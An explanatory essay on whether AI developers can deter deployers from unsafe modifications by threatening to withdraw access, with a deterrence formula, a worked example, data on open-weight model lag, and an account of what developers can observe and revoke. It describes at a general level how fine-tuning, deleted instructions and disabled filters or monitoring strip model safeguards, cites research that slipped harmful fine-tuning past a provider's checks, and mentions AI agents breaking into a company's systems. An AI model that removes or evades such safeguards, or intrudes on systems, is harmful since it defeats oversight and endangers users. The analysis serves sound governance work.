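# Can AI developers deter unsafe modifications by threatening to withdraw access?

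## What can a deployer change, and what can a developer take away?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly sell access to them without handing over the models themselves. The model runs on computers that the company or a cloud partner controls, and customers send it text and receive its answers over the internet. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides who gets access to it. The deployer is the company or public body that uses the model in a product or in its own work.

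Because the developer keeps the model, it can threaten to cut off any deployer that makes the model unsafe, for instance by training away its refusals or switching off the filters around it. Whether the threat works depends first on what the deployer can change and what the developer can take back. It also depends on what else the deployer could use and whether anyone believes the developer would give up a paying customer.

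Suppose a garden-supply retailer wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about plants, orders and the safe use of weedkiller. The retailer cannot train its own model, so it opens an account with a developer, pays for the amount of text the model handles, and writes software that passes customers' questions to the model and shows them the replies. Many organisations work this way. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which rents out OpenAI's models and lets customers adapt them, grew from just over 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

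### The changes a deployer can make

Deployers rent general models mainly to adapt them to a particular trade, so the great majority of changes are harmless. An unsafe modification is a change by the deployer to the model, its instructions, filters, tools or monitoring that raises the risk of serious harm. Legal definitions of a modifier are narrower. According to Williams and colleagues, a change can raise risk by weakening the developer's safety features or by making the model more capable, including at harmful tasks.

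The deepest change is further training, or fine-tuning. The deployer supplies a fairly small set of examples, and the training process adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit them. Our retailer might use old customer conversations to teach the assistant the names of its products. It doesn't need a copy of the model, since some developers offer fine-tuning as a service on their own machines. But a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests also comes from training, and more training can weaken or remove it. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed the refusals cheaply and kept most of the model's abilities. In one of them, Halawi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's own service to train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and the service's checks didn't catch them. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning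 on ordinary, harmless datasets can also make a model less safe, so even an honest retailer could weaken its assistant's safety by accident. These results show that fine-tuning can undo safety training, but they don't show how often this happens today, because the models are now several generations old and developers have worked on their safeguards since.

System instructions are a much lighter change. They are the text a deployer places before every customer's message to tell the model its job. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 whose instructions led it to answer questions about mathematics and refuse all others. That restriction came from a few lines of text, and whoever wrote them could delete them in a minute. If the retailer deletes the line that confines its assistant to gardening, the assistant will discuss anything that the model's training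 and the developer's filters allow.

Filters are separate programs that read a model's inputs or outputs and block certain material. Together with the monitoring that runs around a model in use, they make up its safety stack. Some filters run on the developer's side and some on the deployer's, and a deployer can have decent motives for loosening its own. A filter that blocks talk of poisons will also block questions about slug pellets, and the retailer's customers will complain. But a looser filter will also let through the occasional question from someone who wants to poison a neighbour's dog. Developers sometimes agree to such changes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version effective 12 November 2026, invites customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences to apply for adjusted safeguards. Weakening a filter is therefore a breach only if the developer has not agreed to it.

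Added tools and permissions raise risk differently, because they let the model act as well as produce text. The retailer might connect the assistant to its payment system so that it can issue refunds, and later let it do so without a member of staff approving each one. The model would make errors no more often than before, but those errors could now pay out money. Deployers can also write scaffolding, which is software that strings many calls to a model together so that it can work through a long task on its own. This can make the model much more capable. Davidson and colleagues (2023), whose results Williams and colleagues summarise, studied tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning and similar techniques. For most techniques, achieving the same improvement through the original training would have taken more than five times as much computing power, and for many it would have taken more than twenty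 times as much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic's policy makes users, including deployers, responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems.

Unlike the other changes, removing monitoring leaves every answer as it was, but it makes a bad answer less likely to be noticed. The retailer might stop keeping records of conversations to save money, or stop recording which customer asked what. The developer cannot easily make up for this, because only the deployer is well placed to do this monitoring. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that a developer can identify its own paying customers fairly easily, but that the people who use those customers' applications are harder to identify, and that doing so may take identity checks and data-sharing.

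### Modifying a model and misusing one

Suppose the retailer instead leaves the assistant alone and asks the same model to write two hundred fake customer reviews of a rival's compost. The retailer hasn't modified the model, but it has breached the developer's usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models.

Developers' rules cover both forbidden uses of a model and attempts to bypass its safeguards, and attach the same penalties to both. Most of Anthropic's policy lists forbidden uses, such as weapons design, covert surveillance and invented personas. In a separate clause, Anthropic also forbids users from intentionally bypassing its guardrails without authorisation. OpenAI warns in its *Usage Policies* that users who circumvent its safeguards may lose access, and in *Our commitment to community safety* it lists attempts to do so alongside threats and weapons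 development.

Forbidden uses are still worth distinguishing from unsafe modifications, because many of the documented disputes in which a developer threatened or ended a customer's access concern such uses or contract terms and involve no modification. A developer that drops the retailer over fake reviews has shown that it will give up a customer, but not that it would notice a retrained model or a missing filter. The harm also spreads differently, since fake reviews stop when the retailer stops writing them, whereas an assistant without its safeguards is open to every visitor to the website, including people whose aims the retailer would find appalling.

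Talking a model into a harmful answer is a borderline case, because it makes no lasting change to the model but still falls under Anthropic's clause on guardrails. In *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the law firm Marks & Clerk warns companies that run a customer-facing chatbot on Claude, Anthropic's model, that their users' behaviour may put them in breach.

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models. They suggest that it is hard to prove a modification caused the harm, and that journalists tend to report the misuse of an AI system without asking whether anyone had altered the underlying model. That explanation seems fair, but the worry about unsafe modifications still rests more on experiments than on documented harm.

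### Structured access

Structured access is the idea that renting out a model is a safety measure as well as a way to make money. Shevlane gave the fullest early account of it. The developer controls how users interact with the model, to prevent them from using it harmfully or getting around the restrictions by altering it or building a copy. His early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI put behind an interface in 2020, partly for business reasons and partly because it feared that an openly released model would help people mass-produce disinformation.

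A trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that does work. A developer can let people use the tool for some purposes without giving them the file. Handing over part of the file does not give the developer the same control. Shevlane describes DialoGPT, a chatbot whose creators at Microsoft worried about its offensive replies. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not generate any text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the complete system. No amount of disclosure allowed the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Published information also spreads to people the developer never chose, and the developer cannot take it back.

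Shevlane's two families of controls match the two kinds of misconduct above. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls keep the user from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. He thinks, plausibly, that use controls achieve little without the others, because a deployer who can retrain the model can remove a rule against helping with poisons. He would still allow modification. A developer can let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers and vet what they propose to do.

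All of this holds only while the developer keeps the model's weights private. Once it publishes them, anyone can run and alter their own copy, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that restrictions on access are then largely unenforceable. Shevlane also considers a political objection, that structured access gives a few companies a great deal of power. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that open release lets each user do as they please but gives users no collective say over how others use the technology. Arrangements for outside control would still have to be built, and until they exist, the developer decides who loses access.

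### The steps of withdrawal

Withdrawal is any step the developer takes to reduce or end a deployer's access. In its current policy, Anthropic reserves the right to warn a user, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. O'Brien and colleagues call such measures deployment corrections and sort a longer list of them by what each one restricts.

The mildest step is a warning, which leaves the service unchanged but lets the retailer know that someone is watching. The next step is a rate limit. The assistant still works but can answer only so many customers an hour, which could hurt the retailer in the planting season. After that, the developer can remove a single capability. It might end the retailer's right to fine-tune, withdraw one fine-tuned version, or stop the model from calling outside tools. This is often the most suitable step when the complaint is about a modification, because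 it undoes the change and leaves the rest of the service running.

Suspension cuts off all access until the parties settle the matter. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, let the company suspend "any portion or all" of a customer's services if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of its users, is breaking the use restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes an abrupt case in which the firm Belo lost access for 60 employees at once, after a message that cited the usage policy without identifying the rule.

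Termination ends the relationship, at least on paper. Anthropic also forbids banned customers from returning through a new account, presumably because some try. The furthest step is to refuse the deployer future models. Developers replace their models every few months, so a retailer shut out of new versions falls steadily behind competitors that still get them. Combined with termination, this refusal makes the loss permanent. A developer could also refuse future models but leave the current service in place, in which case the harm to the deployer would be small at first and grow with every release.

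How much evidence a developer requires before acting matters as much as how severe the action is. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that it might act if it learned that a user had violated the policy. The current text lets it act if it suspects a violation. Anthropic has also added a warning to its list of possible steps. Together, these changes make it easier for Anthropic to act and to begin with a mild step.

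### Deterring harm and stopping it

Withdrawal can reduce harm in two ways. It can act as a deterrent, as when the retailer's manager considers loosening the filter but leaves it alone because doing so would probably mean losing the assistant. If the threat works perfectly, the developer never has to carry it out. Withdrawal can also stop harm that is already under way. If the developer discovers the loosened filter and switches off the service, the dangerous answers stop even if the manager never considered losing access. Shevlane's case for structured access is mostly about stopping harm in this second way. He writes about monitoring how customers use a model, blocking those who break the rules, and retracting capabilities that turn out to be harmful.

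A threat to withdraw access deters a deployer only if the deployer knows the rule, realises that its change would break it, and expects the developer both to find out and to act. To stop harm by withdrawing access, the developer only has to find out and be able to cut the deployer off. The difference matters when a deployer makes a model unsafe by accident. A retailer that damages its assistant's safety by training it on harmless conversations has made no choice that a threat could have changed. At most, the threat might have persuaded it to test the assistant before putting it online.

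A single step may not both end the current danger and deter future unsafe modifications. Refusing to provide the next model might frighten a deployer a good deal, but the unsafe assistant it already has keeps running. Quietly withdrawing one fine-tuned version ends the danger that day, but if the retailer loses nothing else, it may well try again. Suspending access on suspicion, without giving a reason, is quick, which matters when people could get hurt. But it deters poorly because a customer that does not know which rule it broke can hardly avoid breaking it again, and other customers learn only that the service may disappear.

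Withdrawing access also has limits. The developer cannot recall answers the assistant has already given, and it can shut off only its own model. The retailer can take its loosened instructions to another developer, or to a model whose weights anyone may download, and put the same unsafe assistant back online.

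## When would the threat of losing access stop a deployer?

The retailer would have little reason to fear losing its account if it could put the same assistant back online within a week using someone else's model. A rebuild that took months would give it good reason, but only if it expected the developer to notice the change and act on it.

### The deterrence condition

The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of his 1968 essay. Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in other ways. A higher chance of conviction or a larger punishment lowers an offender's expected gain, and so reduces the number of offences. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, the deterrent is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so a 5% chance of a €2,000 fine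 deters as much as a certain fine of €100.

For a deployer considering an unsafe modification, the punishment is withdrawal. Let d be the chance that the developer detects the modification and c the chance that it acts once it knows. Let L be the deployer's loss from withdrawal and G its gain from the modification, both in money. The threat deters when

d × c × L > G

The value of d depends mostly on how much of the deployer's system the developer can see, and c depends mostly on what the developer would lose by dropping a customer. Because the terms multiply, a high value for one can't make up for a value near zero for another, so a developer that detects every modification but never withdraws access deters nobody. Since d × c can't exceed 1, a deployer that values a modification more than its access (G greater than L) will go ahead even if withdrawal is certain.

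G is only the gain over what the deployer could get with permission. If the developer would take only a few days to approve a looser filter for questions about slug pellets, the retailer gains very little by loosening it in secret. Becker similarly argues that crime should fall when lawful work pays better. A developer can therefore improve its deterrence without threatening anyone, by approving harmless requests quickly.

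L takes more working out. It depends on the deployer's outside option, the best alternative it has if it loses access. Let a be the amount per month by which the developer's model is worth more to the deployer than that alternative, m the number of months until a substitute catches up, and s the one-off cost of switching. Then

L = (a × m) + s

The alternative may be another developer's closed model, which customers can use but not download, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A deployer that would drop its modification after a ban could switch to another closed model and might lose very little. A deployer determined to keep its modification has more reason to choose an open-weight model, because another closed-model developer may well forbid the same modification and cut it off too. For this second deployer, m depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best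 closed ones.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the retailer is a large chain whose assistant earns €0.5m a month more on the developer's model than on the best substitute. An equally good substitute will arrive in 4 months, and moving to it will cost €1m, so L is 4 × €0.5m + €1m, or €3m. The chain can save €1m by switching off the filter on dangerous chemicals and dismissing the staff who monitor conversations.

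The chain thinks the developer has a 50% chance of finding out about the modification and, if it does, a 40% chance of withdrawing access. Withdrawal would cost the chain €3m, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × €3m, or €0.6m. That is less than the €1m it would save, so the threat fails. With d × c at 0.2, L would have to be more than five times G to deter the chain, and here it is only three times G.

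| Case | c | Months to catch up | L | Expected loss | Does it deter a €1m gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 4 | €3m | €0.6m | No |
| Developer more likely to act | 0.9 | 4 | €3m | €1.35m | Yes |
| Substitute further behind | 0.4 | 12 | €7m | €1.4m | Yes |
| Developer more likely to act, but the chain has a backup ready | 0.9 | 4 | €2.2m | €0.99m | No, just |

Raising c from 0.4 to 0.9 does about as much as tripling the time a substitute needs. The developer has some control over c, but that time depends mostly on its competitors. The deployer can weaken the threat by preparing to switch. In the last row, the chain has already tested a second model and can move for €0.2m instead of €1m, and even a developer that nearly always acts on what it finds doesn't quite deter it.

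### What the condition leaves out

The product d × c × L is an average loss, but few companies judge a small chance of ruin by its average loss alone. Becker showed that offenders who dislike risk respond more to a percentage increase in the penalty than to the same percentage increase in the chance of punishment, while offenders who like risk do the opposite. A small firm whose only product runs on one model could go bankrupt if it lost access, so the threat probably deters it more than the formula implies. But a start-up that will fail unless it grows fast may well risk losing access.

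The condition also leaves out mistaken withdrawals. If the developer sometimes cuts off customers that have done nothing wrong, complying carries a risk too, and only the additional risk from making an unsafe modification deters. Suppose the chain in the example faces a 5% chance of losing access even if it changes nothing. Its expected loss when it complies is then €0.15m, which reduces the effective deterrent from €0.6m to €0.45m. Unexplained suspensions like Belo's could have this effect.

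Quick detection also strengthens the threat, because it lowers G. In Becker's version, the offender keeps the proceeds and is then punished, but a deployer that loses access in the second week has hardly begun to collect its savings. If detection is slow, the deployer gains now and loses access perhaps a year later, if at all.

The people who make the change may not bear the loss. An engineer who disables a filter to meet a deadline gets most of the benefit, but the company would lose access. L in the example is the loss from complete withdrawal, so the relevant loss is much smaller if the deployer expects a warning or a rate limit the first time. Bad publicity and legal penalties would add to the loss.

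### How far behind are the substitutes?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Its researchers compared models using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better.

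The test was lenient. The researchers recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, or about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises about 14 points a year. In the invented example, a seven-month gap would raise the chain's expected loss to €0.9m, which still wouldn't be enough to deter it.

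The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers tune them to the public ones, and that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. But unreleased models matter here only for customers with early or special access, because other deployers have no access to lose.

Tests of hacking ability give similar figures. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results for two open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The stronger was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack that required 32 steps through a company's network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models released in the first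 nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent figure. In October 2026, it put open models six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber, and GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

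A lag on a benchmark costs a deployer money only if its work needs the best model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most use on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering hundreds of models, went to models well below the frontier. Programmers used models close to the top of the range, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Open models also cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability.

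A gardening assistant is probably closer to translation than to programming. An open model may already be good enough for the retailer, which would make m zero and reduce L to the cost of switching. In the pricing model in *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics), customers who get little value from AI likewise move to cheap open models, while those who get a lot stay with expensive ones. Even demanding customers now have more choice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

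For a deployer that competes on quality, however, counting only the months until a substitute matches the lost model may understate the loss. In four months the chain might have an open model as good as the one it lost, but its competitors would by then have something better. Customers seem unlikely to choose a garden retailer by the quality of its assistant, but that is roughly how they choose coding tools. If customers do choose this way, the deployer's monthly loss continues for as long as the ban does.

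### How readily do customers switch?

To switch models, the retailer would have to pay for new software, rewrite its instructions for a model that responds to them differently, repeat any fine-tuning, and check again that the assistant doesn't recommend the wrong dose of weedkiller. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of companies that host open models, lists migration cost and the testing a customer has already done among the things that determine which models people use.

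No source measures these costs directly, so researchers have looked at what customers do. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used daily usage figures from OpenRouter between January and April 2025 to study the release of three new models. Customers took up each model within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell but there was no obvious fall in the use of competing models, because Anthropic's customers mostly moved to the newer model.

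When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later, customers adopted it quickly but still used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more, even though Google's model cost less than half as much per unit of text and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Fradkin finds this puzzling because switching models on OpenRouter takes very little effort. He suggests that customers may have stayed with Claude for qualities that benchmarks miss, for its brand, or for its fit with particular coding tools.

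The strength of a threat depends on which of these explanations is right. If customers stay because Claude is better for their work, the monthly advantage a is large. If they stay because their tools fit it, s is large. Either way, they would lose something if Anthropic cut them off. But if they stay because they haven't bothered to try anything else, L may be close to zero, and they would find that out soon after a ban.

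Fradkin also found that popular apps used several models at once, which would make switching easier because the app already has a connection to the alternative. Demirer and colleagues, whose paper supersedes his, added records from firms that used Microsoft's Azure service. The share of these firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most firms with several models put over 90% of their use into one, which suggests that they were testing the others rather than keeping them ready as replacements. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm with two models often had only one supplier. The Azure figures are therefore weak evidence about how easily a firm could leave a developer.

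Industry data suggests that customers tend to stay with their AI providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites an industry report in which 11% of business teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Companies tended to add new providers without dropping the old ones. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's own analysis of 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that developers count to measure use), concludes that price explains little about which models people choose, and that customers tend to stay with the first model that solves a real problem for them.

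The market has changed a good deal since those data were collected. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23%, although their total use was still growing. Comparing the two figures overstates the fall somewhat, because the first covers all closed models and the second covers only those from four developers. The share of open models also fluctuated during 2025, rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August and returning to 25% by December, according to Demirer and colleagues.

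Even so, a shift of this size in about a year suggests that users can switch models without much difficulty, at least on OpenRouter. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and much of its traffic comes from programmers and role-play apps. A hospital that has spent a year testing one model for use with patients would find it much harder to switch.

All of this evidence concerns customers who were free to stay. A forced move is different because the deployer can't choose when to switch and may have no assistant while it rebuilds. There are fewer cases of forced moves, though the toy maker FoloToy did change supplier after OpenAI cut it off.

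### Capabilities without a substitute

L should be largest where the deployer has no comparable alternative. Gated access, in which a developer releases a capability only to vetted organisations that accept its conditions, creates this situation. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which organisations could use its model Mythos before general release, so that they could prepare their defences against the kind of attacks the model made possible. OpenAI said in its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra that it plans to widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

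A bank might use a gated model to find holes in its software before criminals do. The monthly advantage is large, because the next best model may miss an important hole. The wait for a substitute is long or at least unknown. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and it warns that the lag it measured for earlier models doesn't predict when open models will match these two. If the bank breaks the conditions, it can't just open an account elsewhere, because another developer with a similar model will want to vet it too and will presumably ask why it lost access. The bank's situation is therefore closer to the table's row for a 12-month gap than to the row for a four-month gap.

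This leverage may not last, however. AISI dates both of those jumps to April 2026, so a second developer had a strong cyber model almost as soon as the first. Open models have recently lagged by six or seven months, and if that continues, deployers could download a substitute for a gated capability after about that long. A weaker model can also be good enough for some of the work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

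The bank may also need the model less over time, since the first few weeks of searching are likely to find the worst vulnerabilities. After that, it would lose less if the developer cut off its access. The developer can restore its leverage by offering a better gated model, but only if it stays ahead of its rivals and doesn't sell the new capability to everyone.

Gated programmes also reach few deployers, and probably not the ones most likely to remove safeguards. A bank's security team that has passed vetting to get a model has little to gain from making it unsafe. The retailer has more to gain from loosening a filter, and it can buy a good enough model from several companies or download one.

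## What can a developer see and switch off?

How well a developer can detect an unsafe modification and act on it depends largely on whose computers run the model. If the garden retailer sends its customers' questions to machines the developer controls, the developer handles every question. If the retailer has downloaded the model, the developer may not know the retailer uses it. The table compares five arrangements.

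| Arrangement | What the developer can observe | What it can revoke | How fast | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own interface | Instructions, questions, answers and fine-tuning data, unless privacy terms limit this | One capability, one account or the whole model | Within hours | Nobody's |
| Resale through a cloud company | Little directly, because the cloud company keeps the records | The same, but through the cloud company | Within hours if the cloud company agrees | The cloud company's |
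| A dedicated or classified cloud | Whatever the cloud operator and the customer's secrecy rules allow | The same, subject to the customer's contract | Depends on the operator and the contract | The operator's, and often the customer's |
| An isolated installation on the deployer's machines | Nothing, unless the deployer reports it or admits inspectors | Updates, support and future models | Only when the deployer next needs one of these | The deployer's |
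| Openly released weights | Only what becomes public | Legal permission to use the model, and future models | Never, for copies already made | That of everyone who holds a copy, or a court's |

### The developer's own interface

Each request from the retailer's software contains the system instructions, the customer's question and usually the conversation so far. So the developer can see that the retailer has deleted the line limiting its assistant to gardening, or has given the model a tool for issuing refunds. It can't see a filter that the retailer runs on its own servers, or whether an employee still approves each refund.

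By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These may include customers' prompts, the model's answers and the results from classifiers that check both. OpenAI stores fine-tuning files and jobs until the customer deletes them, even for customers whose other traffic it doesn't keep. On a hosted service, retraining is among the easiest changes to inspect, because the developer can check the training examples before and test the model after. Inspection can still miss harmful changes, as it did when harmful training got past OpenAI's checks in an experiment by Halawi and colleagues.

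A developer can switch off a hosted model quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an order at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026 barring foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was disabling both models for all users late that day, according to Fortune (2026), and later restored general access to Fable 5. No deployer had done anything wrong, so the episode shows only how fast a developer can withdraw access.

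Anthropic argued that it had to cut everyone off because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. A developer can switch off a model for everybody without knowing who its users are, but to punish one deployer it has to find the right account.

### Resale through a cloud company

Many organisations rent models from a cloud company they already use. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Claude and other developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and runs. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it can't read the logs, the customers' prompts or the answers.

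Anthropic could briefly see much more. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic to use the model. Anthropic would keep this data for 30 days and could have people review it. AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported strong objections. The security researcher Chris Farris argued that AWS had broken Bedrock's main promise, to stand between companies and model makers. A German user called the change a deal breaker, and another customer pointed out that it could not legally share health data without a further agreement.

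AWS has since replaced this arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps prompts and answers from the Fable models for up to 30 days and may review them, but doesn't share them with Anthropic. Anthropic made this review a condition of offering the models, so it can require AWS to monitor customers it can't monitor itself.

Bedrock also enforces this condition automatically. If a customer sets its account to keep no data and then calls a Fable model, Bedrock refuses the request. The developer doesn't have to detect this change or decide on a penalty, because a customer that switches off the monitoring immediately loses the model unless it has an approved exemption. In the deterrence condition, d × c is therefore close to 1 for this change. The method works only for monitoring that the cloud company controls. AWS wouldn't learn from it that the retailer had dismissed the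 staff who read its assistant's conversations.

For other breaches, Anthropic depends on AWS. AWS's page *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows AWS to suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock. The June 2026 version also described automated tests that could reject a fine-tuned model for breaking its developer's terms, and allowed AWS to share classifier statistics with developers. The November version omits both. When the government order arrived in June, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access to its models, and InfoQ reported that AWS announced the request the same day.

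AWS could be slower to act against a valuable customer, which probably spends far more on other AWS services than on Claude. But AWS also wants to keep selling Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could make stricter enforcement a condition of supplying the next one.

### Dedicated clouds and isolated installations

Governments and their contractors often use separate clouds with tighter rules on who may run them and where the data goes. AWS (2026) announced in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was available on GovCloud, its cloud for US government work. Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as a Covered Model, its term for a model whose abilities call for additional safeguards. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic applies the same data retention and access policies wherever it offers such a model, so a government agency doesn't avoid them by choosing a different cloud.

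In a classified cloud, secrecy rules would limit who could carry out those policies. The developer would need staff with the right security clearance to read the logs, or would have to trust the operator's account of them. The operator could still switch the model off, but the customer might have negotiated a say in when. OpenAI nevertheless limited its contract with the US military to cloud deployment, which leaves more room for monitoring than handing over a copy of the model.

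An isolated installation runs on the deployer's own machines with no connection to the developer, so the developer can't see any traffic or stop the model remotely. Anthropic has testified that this is the case when Claude runs on isolated military networks. A developer can still refuse to provide updates, technical support and future models, but this would affect the deployer only when it next needed one of them.

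A developer could build some controls into the copy it hands over. Shevlane describes software that limits how a local model may be used and resists attempts to alter it, and compares this with proposals for hardware locks on DNA-printing machines. He still prefers the cloud, where the developer can change the controls later. A licence key that expires unless the developer renews it would restore some power to withdraw access. But a hospital or an army would have good reason to refuse a model that might stop working in an emergency, especially if it depended heavily on the model.

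### How else might a developer find out?

Logs record the model's inputs and outputs, but a deployer can make many changes outside the model. The developer needs information from inside the deployer or from people who use its product to learn that a filter is disabled or that staff now skip an approval step.

An audit right is a contract term that lets the developer inspect the deployer's systems or records. Inspectors could see whether the retailer's filter still runs and who approves refunds. But inspections are occasional and take skilled staff, so they suit a large contract better than an account that a retailer opened online. Asking the customer questions takes less work. When AWS's automated checks find a possible violation, AWS may ask the customer about its use of Bedrock. Asking can't confirm that the answer is true, but AWS may suspend a customer that doesn't reply.

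Staff on site see more than inspectors do, because they are there on ordinary days. A developer that sends engineers to help a bank build its system would probably hear about a plan to remove a safeguard, perhaps before anyone carried it out. But the engineers' job is to make the project succeed, and reporting the customer could end it. Most deployers, including the garden retailer, are too small to get such help.

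Outside testers can buy the product or visit the website and see how the assistant behaves, without the deployer's permission. Testers found faults in FoloToy's AI teddy bear this way. This kind of testing catches harmful behaviour whether the cause was retraining, a missing filter or poor instructions. It works well for products the public can use, but not for systems that only a company's own staff can reach.

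For those systems, the best source may be an employee who objects. They can explain what changed and who ordered it, which the developer would otherwise have to infer from the model's traffic. But a developer can't count on someone coming forward, particularly if they could lose their job for it. Publishing an address for reports and promising to keep the sender's name private would at least make reporting easier.

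All these methods miss some unsafe modifications and produce false alarms. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic later restored Belo's service and that the unexplained suspension was apparently a false positive, probably from an automated system. A developer that relies on automated flags to catch more breaches will also cut off more innocent customers unless someone checks the flags first.

### What privacy terms hide

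Checking flags is harder under zero data retention, where the developer promises not to store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they handle other people's confidential information. OpenAI offers it to customers it approves and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

Under zero retention, a developer can still use automated classifiers to examine each exchange as it happens, but can't compare exchanges. A question about how much slug bait would harm a dog could come from a worried owner, but twenty such questions from one account look more suspicious. An unsafe modification can also be hard to detect from a single exchange. One bad answer from the retailer's assistant may be an ordinary error, while a steady increase in bad answers suggests that somebody has removed a safeguard.

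Anthropic and OpenAI both made this argument in 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, but the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers examine interactions one at a time.

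Each company has designed a system that searches stored data for patterns without letting the company's staff read it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in stages from autumn 2026, can keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems analyse recent traffic, and any warnings go directly to the customer, whose employees investigate. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks whose rules strictly limit who may see certain information.

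This arrangement should help a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password. It does much less to deter the bank itself, because if its managers had decided to remove a safeguard, the warning would go to the bank. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives the developer more information to act on. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the problem's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to enforce its rules. The customer can then choose to share the underlying data if it wants to appeal.

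An alert that names only a category is weak grounds for ending a large contract. If OpenAI's system flagged a possible cyberattack, for example, OpenAI wouldn't know whether the customer was attacking somebody or testing its own defences. It would probably have to ask the customer first, and the customer would decide how much to show. Privacy terms can therefore lower c, the chance that the developer acts, as well as d.

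Developers can also withdraw privacy terms. OpenAI reserves the right to end a customer's zero data retention on particular models, after giving written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read content that its classifiers flag. Anthropic is letting eligible customers use the Fable models without data retention until its new system is ready, but says it may withdraw this option in response to misuse. Its usage policy and live classifiers still apply to these customers.

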